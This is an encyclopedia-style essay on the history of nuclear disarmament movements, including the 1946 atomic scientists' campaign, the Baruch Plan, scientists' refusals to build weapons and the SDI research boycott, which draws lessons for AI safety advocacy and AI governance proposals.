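# Lessons from nuclear disarmament movements for AI safety strategy

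## The nuclear campaigns and why AI safety advocates study them

Nuclear disarmament movements are organized efforts to limit or abolish nuclear weapons. The first formed in 1945, within months of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and new ones have appeared at intervals since. Some members advised governments in private and others marched. Several treaties followed, though historians disagree about how much the movements contributed to them.

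AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, which many who work on it believe could include human extinction. Its advocates study the campaigns against nuclear weapons from 1945 onward because those campaigners faced a similar problem in trying to restrain a technology while rival states competed to build more of it.

### What made nuclear weapons a political problem

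A fission bomb splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split releases energy and neutrons, which split more nuclei in a chain reaction that lasts a fraction of a second. The hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952, uses a fission explosion to force light nuclei to fuse, and it can release hundreds of times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Tests above ground scattered fallout, radioactive debris that winds carry across borders. According to the US National Archives' *Milestone Documents*, public attention to the tests grew as people learned that the debris had reached every region of the world.

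A nuclear power plant relies on the same chain reaction, but operators hold it at a slow, steady rate and use the heat to generate electricity. Ordinary reactor fuel is too dilute to explode like a bomb. The dangers of a plant are accidents that release radioactivity, waste that stays hazardous for a very long time, and the chance that a state will use its civilian equipment or material to make weapons. A person can therefore oppose the weapons and favour the plants, or the reverse.

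Governments that hold nuclear weapons justify them mainly by deterrence, the threat of retaliation so destructive that no enemy will attack first. In *How to Save the World*, the social movement scholar David S. Meyer describes a weakness that has troubled strategists since the 1950s. The harder it is to imagine a president using the weapons, the less the threat deters anyone. President Eisenhower threatened "massive retaliation", but some strategists doubted that an enemy would believe him. His successors added smaller weapons for a "flexible response" to lesser attacks, and the early Reagan administration wanted forces able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. Each attempt to make the threat more believable also made it look more likely that the weapons would be used, which gave people a reason to protest.

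Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads, raised a related worry. A state that trusted its defences might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would have a reason to build more missiles to get through them.

Very few people make nuclear policy. In the United States, Meyer writes, state and local officials have no access to it, and judges and even members of Congress can usually affect it only indirectly. Critics have long called the strategists and officials who do make it a priesthood.

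### The main agreements

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons that leave the weapons in existence. Abolition, also called disarmament, means eliminating nuclear weapons altogether. The main agreements so far are arms control:

- 1963, Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
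- 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty: states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and states that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament.
- 1972, ABM Treaty and SALT I: the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers.
- 1987, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: the two countries eliminated an entire category of missiles, those launched from the ground with intermediate range.
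- 1991, START I: the two countries agreed to significant cuts in their long-range nuclear forces.
- 2010, New START: the United States and Russia capped their deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each; the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The test ban left a large gap by allowing underground explosions that sent no radioactive debris across a border, according to DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty*. The agreements of 1972 came out of talks in Helsinki and Vienna. In *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires*, Benson (2026) credits them and their successors with largely preventing an unrestrained build-up for more than half a century. New START also limited each side to 800 launchers, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026).

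No binding limit on American and Russian long-range weapons remains. President Putin had offered to keep to the New START caps informally for a year, but Washington gave no formal answer before the treaty lapsed, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and China's disarmament ambassador said his country would not join negotiations at this stage. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence from a 1985 joint statement by Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, according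 to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

### Four groups and two ways of seeking influence

The people who tried to restrain nuclear technology fall roughly into four groups, with a good deal of traffic between them.

Arms control insiders were the officials, negotiators and specialist advisers who sought agreed limits from within government or close to it. From 1961, many American insiders worked in or with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Meyer argues that the steady presence of trained staff kept arms control on the government's internal agenda even when the public lost interest. Insiders generally accepted deterrence and wanted to make it cheaper and less likely to fail.

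Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied politicians and tried to educate voters. In 1946 Albert Einstein, speaking for a similar scientists' committee, said that "to the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy."

In *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009), the historian Lawrence Wittner counts three waves of mass campaigns against nuclear weapons. The first came in the late 1940s, when atomic scientists, pacifists, advocates of world government and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki raised the alarm. Hydrogen bomb tests set off the second in the late 1950s, during which campaigners founded Women Strike for Peace and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). The third began in the late 1970s and produced the Nuclear Weapons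 Freeze Campaign ("the Freeze"), which demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Members of these coalitions seldom agreed on how far to go. Within a single march against a missile system, some wanted to stop that system and others wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

Opponents of nuclear power usually faced utilities and regulators, but many of them also campaigned against the bomb. Evangelista (2026), in *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, describes how, in the late 1970s, critics of nuclear power joined older "Ban the Bomb" activists and veterans of the civil rights and anti-Vietnam War movements to oppose the arms race. The two causes could still succeed or fail separately, since a country can close its reactors and keep its warheads.

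All these people had to choose between an inside game and an outside game, or combine the two. The inside game means seeking influence from within institutions, as an adviser, official, employee or trusted expert. The outside game means applying public pressure through protest, petitions, ballots, media or boycotts. SANE and a more radical group, the Committee for Non-Violent Action, deliberately divided the work, with SANE using conventional politics and the Committee using direct action.

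Money and access tend to go with the inside game, but Meyer observes that well-funded organizations build up an infrastructure that makes it hard for them to change their demands or tactics, while small committed groups can act more dramatically but rarely get a meeting. He also finds that large movements usually start when experts disagree and one faction loses. He argues, following the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, that the losers of a policy fight have an interest in bringing in more people. On this account, insiders often start the outside game themselves after their usual channels fail.

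### The comparison in the AI debate

AI safety advocates have so far worked mostly from inside institutions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes advocates who took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and credits this approach with some results: President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a British government institute that tests AI models, and testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken parts of the Act. Some advocates have since turned to demonstrations and hunger strikes. Others, including the policy writer Anton Leicht, fear that a mass movement would take up unworkable demands and associate serious organizations with people officials regard as cranks.

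Supporters and critics of an AI freeze now both argue from nuclear history. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* urges campaigners to copy the nuclear Freeze movement's simple two-sided demand and to depend less on "wonky proposals and inside-game influence". A coalition had already called a national walkout under the same slogan for 20 October 2026 (Irreplaceable, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). Rothman's *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026) attacks the use of the Freeze as a model and recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the Freeze an idea of "unmatched strategic vacuity".

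People draw different precedents from nuclear history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI may cause human extinction, has proposed a draft agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* looks to the Manhattan Project scientists and concludes that AI researchers, too, have influence and responsibility. The interest extends beyond the left. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, the conservative columnist Rob Maness (2026) wants policymakers to apply nuclear lessons to AI. Scholars dispute how far the two technologies resemble each other.

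The subject has some urgency because AI executives have asked for restraint. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the US government should have the power to temporarily halt development of advanced systems, and the leaders of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* also reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely.

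### How to judge a movement's influence

A claim that a campaign worked is a claim about its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign, so historians have to infer it.

Historians judging a movement's influence first need to decide what to measure. Meyer proposes tracking official doctrine, weapons programmes, military spending, arms control, political rhetoric and popular culture, which can move in different directions. As the Freeze declined in the 1980s, Reagan was speaking more mildly about nuclear war, but military spending was still rising and NATO was placing new missiles in Europe. A historian who measures influence by speeches would count that moment as a success, but missile numbers would not support that judgment, at least until the reductions of later years.

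The simplest evidence that the campaigns influenced policy is timing. A treaty restricting nuclear tests followed a large international movement against testing, and a treaty restricting missile defences followed a campaign against them. This sequence suggests influence, but campaigns also grow when danger grows. The protests of the early 1980s came after NATO's decision in December 1979 to deploy new missiles in Europe and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the same month. Peace movements have also tended to grow when military spending was increasing. A government that has moved well away from its usual policy may return to it because of cost or its allies' worries, and the protests against the original change will then seem to have caused the return.

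Delay makes the problem worse. Meyer gives an example from the civil rights movement. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 came within months of the marches at Selma, Alabama, but the marches built on a bus boycott ten years earlier and on nearly two decades of lawsuits before that. Anyone who starts the history at Selma will credit the marches with what the boycott and lawsuits helped achieve.

Documents that show decision-makers reacting to pressure are stronger evidence, particularly when officials wrote them for one another. In 1956 Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., the US ambassador to the United Nations, complained to other officials that the atomic bomb had acquired "a bad name" that "seriously inhibits us from using it". Lodge had no wish to flatter protesters, but we cannot tell from his remark whether the bad name came from organized campaigns or simply from what people knew about Hiroshima.

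Memoirs and interviews are weaker evidence, because officials like to take credit for policy changes and rarely give it to demonstrators, especially on national security. Some have deliberately hidden their interest in a movement. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote of the Freeze, "The fact that the activists have our attention should be kept secret." Official silence about a movement is therefore poor evidence that it had no effect. When a former official does credit the public, that counts as some evidence of influence. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that the expected public reaction, above all at home, had kept the United States from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, though he was explaining the decision in retrospect.

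Historians can also compare cases where public pressure was strong with cases where it was weak or absent. The test ban allows this comparison within a single treaty. Fallout had frightened the public, and the treaty ended the tests that spread most of it. Underground testing, which frightened far fewer people, continued, and Meyer notes that the total number of nuclear tests rose after 1963. Public pressure could explain this pattern, but so could the difficulty of verification (checking that the other parties comply), since underground tests were much harder to detect from abroad.

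In 2009 Wittner lamented that the largest American disarmament organization had only 100,000 members, yet the New START treaty followed within a year. Mass protest is evidently not necessary for every agreement, though the negotiators of 2010 inherited methods and institutions that earlier governments had built, partly under public pressure.

Accounts from the movements need as much scrutiny as those from officials, because participants and sympathetic historians tend to claim a great deal. Wittner says that the Reagan administration came in "roaring like a lion" and went out "bleating like a lamb", and he attributes the change to the Freeze. The same article ends with an appeal to join and finance the disarmament movement. His account may still be right, but it relies heavily on the order of events. Meyer points out that movements can also claim too little. They demand much more than they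 can get, so their members may overlook or disown a partial success. The ABM Treaty limited a weapon that activists had campaigned against, but it left offensive missiles in place and helped preserve mutual deterrence, so people who had marched for an end to the arms race found little in it to boast about.

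## The atomic scientists' campaign of 1945–46 and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, the American press treated the physicists who had built the bomb as heroes, and officials who knew nothing about atomic energy needed them to explain it. The scientists used this standing to campaign for civilian rather than army control of the American atomic programme, and for an international body to control the technology before an arms race began. They won most of the domestic argument, but the international negotiations failed.

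### The fight over domestic control

The War Department drafted the May-Johnson bill, which reached Congress in October 1945. The bill would have put atomic research and production under a part-time commission that could include serving military officers, and it would have imposed prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee at first allowed one day of hearings.

The senior advisers Vannevar Bush, James Conant and J. Robert Oppenheimer supported the bill, but most rank-and-file atomic scientists opposed it, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The rank-and-file scientists lacked the advisers' influence with the government, so they went to Congress and the press.

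Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York had already formed local associations. In November 1945 these joined in a Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon opened its membership to other disciplines and became the Federation of American Scientists. Some thirty scientists went to Washington between October and December. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, describes interviews, articles, radio talks and speeches that gave them "influence in excess of their numbers". (The organization survives, and the Federation of American Scientists (2026) recently gathered experts to discuss how lessons from the nuclear age apply to AI.)

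The May-Johnson bill stalled. In December Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission. Liberals generally supported it, while Republicans and conservatives preferred a larger role for the military. In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been operating in Canada and the United States. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, may have leaked the story, though some historians suspect the FBI or the Justice Department. Support for military control rose, and Truman backed away from civilian control. McMahon's side had to accept a military liaison committee with a right to be consulted, and Truman signed the amended bill in August.

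The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, gave the country's atomic plants and materials to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. It also tightened secrecy, and the section on the "dissemination" of information in McMahon's draft became a section on its "control" in the final text. Congress created a legal category, restricted data, which covered almost everything about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, unless the Commission chose to release it. An idea could be secret from the moment a physicist had it, even if he had never worked for the government. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also stopped the United States from sharing such information with its allies. Britain, which had put its own bomb programme into the Manhattan Project, then built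 a bomb alone and tested it in 1952.

The scientists deserve a good share of the credit for defeating the May-Johnson bill, because they prevented the quick vote the War Department had wanted. Senators also had their own reasons to resist a bill that the department and a House committee had rushed. The scientists are harder to blame for the secrecy clauses, but some had played on the same fears. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to urge an American bomb project, and others complained that an official history published in August 1945 had given the Soviets useful information. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the complaint was meant to discredit the army's management. It helped the case for civilian control at the time, but it also supported the view that the country had a secret worth guarding.

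In a September 1945 poll, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% expected other countries to build one soon. Scientists kept explaining that there was no single secret, because the basic physics was public and the rest required industry, skill and money, but they persuaded few people.

The scientists' successful campaign for civilian control also took time. The historian Barton Bernstein judges that in 1946 American scientists gave far more energy and thought to it than to examining their government's plans for international control. Conservatives who sided with the military on the domestic bill also tended to side with it on international control.

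### From Bohr's appeals to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill, in May 1944, and Roosevelt, that August, to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control. He mainly caused Roosevelt to wonder whether he was a security risk, though he left their meeting believing that he had made an impression. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In 1945 other project scientists warned of an arms race in the Franck Report and other papers, but they did not change policy.

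The idea gained official support only after Hiroshima. In November 1945 Bush proposed introducing control in stages: first an exchange of basic science, then inspections, and finally the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a version to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, to work out an American position. He did this partly to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department and away from Congress.

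The committee relied on a board of consultants on which only Oppenheimer knew much about atomic energy. He taught the other members the physics and drafted much of the report, which the board finished in March 1946. The scientists' campaign came as close to writing government policy as any outside campaign of the period.

Oppenheimer's group proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and hold a monopoly on every activity that could lead directly to a bomb. States could keep their own power plants and research under its licence.

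The group chose ownership because it thought inspection would fail. The same mine or refinery can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge how a government meant to use a plant it was entitled to run. Meanwhile, governments would keep building up material and trained staff. The group also doubted that good scientists would want to work as policemen, and without good scientists the inspectors might miss a new method. Under international ownership, a state that opened its own uranium mine would be in breach whatever reason it gave. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history, enforcement relied on transparency and cooperation, with no immediate punishment.

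The plan had its own weaknesses. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding material that would make it useless for bombs. Groves and several scientists objected that this might not work, and it has not worked. The report left open what would happen to the bombs the United States already had, and it set no date for the country to stop making more.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

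In March 1946 Truman made Bernard Baruch, a financier, the American representative on the UN commission, with power to shape the proposal. He chose him largely because Congress and conservatives trusted Baruch. Byrnes had kept sceptical senators out of his diplomacy the previous autumn, and they had undermined it. The scientists disliked the appointment but had no effective way to oppose it. Oppenheimer could not appeal to Truman, who had met him the previous October and afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist".

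Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls, and he presented a plan that departed from the report in four ways:

- Permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto in atomic matters.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
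- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States disclosed nothing comparable.
- Private companies would keep most mining and refining, and the Authority would own only activities dangerous to world security.

Baruch's central demand was to remove the veto over punishing violations, though several Americans told him that the veto hardly mattered. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to war, regardless of any Security Council vote. By then he had told the American public that the point was vital, which left him little room to drop it.

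Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer on 19 June, proposing a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would therefore have disarmed first, with little means of checking on other states. Historians believe Moscow expected a refusal and made the offer for propaganda.

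In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect blocked it. Talks continued, but by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from them. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

### Why the negotiations failed

One explanation is that the offer was a bad one. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace told Truman at the time that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch, he argued, wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. The historian Shane Maddock suspects that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda, whereas the preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it an "early, serious attempt" at control. Baruch's changes are not the whole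 explanation, because the Acheson-Lilienthal plan also had the Soviets disclosing their facilities long before the Americans gave up their bombs.

Other historians emphasize Stalin's role. After August 1945 he was committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors, and he seems to have had little fear of an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb project. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either, so his testimony also supports a third explanation, American unwillingness to disarm.

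General Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman believed him. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected it much sooner and proved far more accurate, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly. A government that expected a long monopoly had little reason to trade it away. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for show. The scientists' forecast did not change the outcome.

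Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail. The hardest to remove was a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American planners where to bomb, and the Soviet leadership would have seen such inspections as a threat to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking or better procedure would have saved the talks. They can imagine success only in a very different world, for instance one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been equal in both conventional and atomic strength.

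Zaidi and Dafoe still find some encouragement in the episode. A proposal that would normally have looked naive became official American policy within a year, because the bomb was so shocking and the war had discredited ordinary diplomacy. Pragmatic officials supported it too, though weakly, and dropped it when relations with Moscow worsened. Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to learn politics and find allies, and suggest looking for officials close to retirement, who are freer to be idealistic. Henry Stimson, for example, made his strongest plea for international control just before he left the War Department.

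They caution that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the result, so they advise readers to focus more on how people made decisions than on the outcome. They had far less material on the Soviet side, so their account of how Washington behaved is more reliable than their judgment that almost nothing could have produced a deal, which depends heavily on what Stalin would have accepted. They also warn that AI is a poor match for the early bomb in several respects, including the dominance of private companies.

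Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 report for the research organization RAND, put more weight on the terms of the offer. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Fairness may have mattered less to Stalin than they suppose, but any government can easily refuse an offer that looks like a trap.

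### The call for a "Baruch Plan for AI"

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI began in 2024 with seed money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and lists ten non-governmental organizations as members. In *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, its president, Rufo Guerreschi, called for a "global federal intergovernmental organization" to manage AI. In an appeal for support, Guerreschi explains that the group now hopes to win over about a dozen people who could persuade Trump to lead a treaty jointly with China. The group remains very small, spending about $7,500 a month according to Manifund's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*. After a first roundtable in Washington, it turned to private consultations.

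Guerreschi's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* promises to avoid the failures of 1946 through a "more effective and inclusive treaty-making model". This would change the procedure for negotiating a treaty, but if Zaidi and Dafoe are right, procedure did not cause the original plan to fail. The campaign's effort to persuade the people around Trump does address one real cause, American unwillingness. However, Truman's example suggests that a president's initial interest guarantees little, and the campaign has no comparable plan for persuading Beijing.

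Other proposals come closer to addressing the deeper causes, though they do not mention Baruch. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other, which was also a problem in 1946. But each government would still have to let outsiders see computing facilities that it may regard as military secrets. A halt would also preserve any existing lead, though it would stop the leading side from extending it.

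A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI addresses the complaint about lock-in more directly. It recommends that the United States and China jointly run the world's best AI laboratory, so that both obtain transformative systems at the same time. Baruch offered the Soviets no comparable arrangement. Each government would still need assurance that the other was not secretly running a better laboratory, so the conflict between transparency and security would return.

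Advocates also disagree about how much power to ask states to give up. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure of 1946 to countries' resistance to surrendering sovereignty and calls for agreements that would make this easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The UN commission dissolved in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded five years later, was much weaker, with no mines and no power to punish, but governments agreed to create it.

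## Scientists who refused to build weapons

While the scientists who lobbied Congress in 1946 offered officials their knowledge, a smaller number withheld their knowledge or labour. Refusal can deprive a project of skills it needs. It can also publicly signal that people who understand a weapon think it wrong or useless, which officials who already oppose the project can cite when arguing with their colleagues.

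Refusals usually shrink a project's workforce by less than they appear to, because managers can hire replacements. Suppose a weapons project employs 100 specialists and 10 of them refuse to continue. If the managers find seven replacements, the project has lost 3% of its staff rather than 10%. If the replacements are less able, and each does 80% as much work as the person who left, the project loses the equivalent of 4.4 people, which is still less than half of the 10 who refused.

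A few refusals matter more when the skill is rare. If three of a project's 100 scientists refuse, and only those three can design the detonator, the other 97 have to wait until they are replaced. Refusals also disrupt a project more when they come early, while only a handful of people understand the problem, or when many people leave at once. Hiring a replacement does less to weaken a refusal's effect as a signal, because it does not erase what the first physicist said on leaving.

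### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Nobody yet knew whether the splitting released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and few laboratories were equipped to find out, so scientists had about as good a chance to withhold the knowledge as they would ever have.

Leo Szilard had worried about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results privately among a few countries, but leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, reports that they thought his reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted money from his patents. In 1939, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised secrecy again at Columbia University.

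On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to accept a majority decision, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers.

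Szilard's friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results in manuscript. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

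Joliot refused to join a plan to withhold research from publication. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, attributes his refusal to one American letter that had already appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart, who had access to private papers and later interviews, gives more reasons. Joliot believed in open science and feared that others would publish first, which could cost his group the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group backed the plan. The French also doubted that private copies could be kept from Germany. Publication continued freely for about another year.

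Secrecy worked better in 1940, when physicists in America and Britain withheld several discoveries. These included the finding that carbon could slow neutrons enough for a reactor to run, and the prediction that reactors could produce plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb.

Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to look for lessons for AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. She also found that Joliot's publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. One scientist's refusal to join the pact therefore did much to defeat it. Hatz summarizes Grace's verdict as limited or ambiguous success, and adds that the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) is more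 sceptical of secrecy because Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos.

Szilard did not want to stop all work on the bomb. In August 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Roosevelt set up a committee, which spent an initial $6,000 on uranium and graphite (Nagamiya, 2026, *The Atomic Bomb*). Grace found no sign that the committee caused the American programme to accelerate later.

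### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

By 1945 Szilard was working for the Manhattan Project in Chicago, where several scientists wanted to influence how the government used the bomb. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in an uninhabited place before any use against Japan. The Franck Report warned that the bomb could not stay a "secret weapon" for "more than a few years" (quoted in Esposito, 2008, *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy*). The government's scientific advisers, among them Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

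In July 1945 Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard sent it through official channels, but General Groves's office held on to it, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Franck and Szilard both dissented in secret and stayed on the project, so their dissent did not reach the public or deprive the project of labour.

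Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944. Like many of the refugees there, he had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he quit after learning in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its effort. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going.

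Rotblat's departure had almost no effect on the bomb. By then the project employed thousands of scientists and engineers, and because he kept silent, nobody could follow his example. He had more influence afterwards, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival states discussed arms control. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### The hydrogen bomb and the Göttingen Eighteen

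In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. Six wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever make one. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it as well.

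The committee had technical doubts too, since nobody yet had a workable design. Most of the commissioners agreed with its advice, but Truman overruled them and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The scientists had reached the right officials at the right time, but the Soviet test and pressure from Congress and the military influenced Truman more.

Truman could also turn to other scientists to build the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and John von Neumann supported the programme and fell out with former colleagues over it, according to *Neutrino Physics in Historical Context* (2019). Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War, at first refused Teller's invitation to join and campaigned publicly against the bomb. He agreed to help after the Korean War began in June 1950. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found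 a promising design, and Bethe did important work on the device that the United States tested in November 1952.

Bethe later explained that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and that by being at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. The first reason is the replaceability argument, which is weaker for a theorist of Bethe's ability than for most people. Dissenting from the inside was also risky. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

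The Göttingen Eighteen made their refusal public from the start. In April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons as a further development of artillery and wanted them for the West German army. Eighteen leading physicists and chemists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, declared that none of them would help to make, test or use atomic weapons. They said they would gladly work on peaceful atomic energy.

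Their refusal could have had more effect than Rotblat's because they made up a large part of a small country's expertise. *Science and the Military*, from the activist magazine Science for the People, claims that the protest "completely killed" a West German bomb project, which overstates its effect. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its soil, and Adenauer's immediate aim was to get access to American ones. He won an absolute majority in the September 1957 election. In 1958 parliament approved equipping the army with systems able to carry nuclear warheads, which stayed in American custody. The declaration did help start a large public campaign, and it would have made any later German bomb project harder to staff.

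### The boycott of Star Wars research

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) became known as Star Wars. Rebecca Slayton's *Discursive Choices* describes it as a greatly enlarged research programme rather than a working weapons system. Researchers therefore had a better chance of affecting it than of affecting a missile already in production.

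In 1984 the Pentagon opened an office under James Ionson to fund research at universities and small businesses. Its briefing document for applicants called their response "immediate and overwhelming". Many physicists resented being counted as supporters. According to Physics Today, Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student at Cornell, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher there, began a campaign against accepting the money in May 1985. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman organized a similar petition at the University of Illinois, and the two groups agreed on a common pledge.

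Thomsen's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018) reprints the full text of the pledge. The signers argued that no defence could reliably protect the American population against a Soviet attack, and that a partial defence would speed up the arms race and endanger existing treaties. They warned that SDI money would bring secrecy to university research. They also argued that researchers who took the money would lend their institutions' names to the programme, whatever they thought of it, and so help it win support in Congress. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress to withdraw support.

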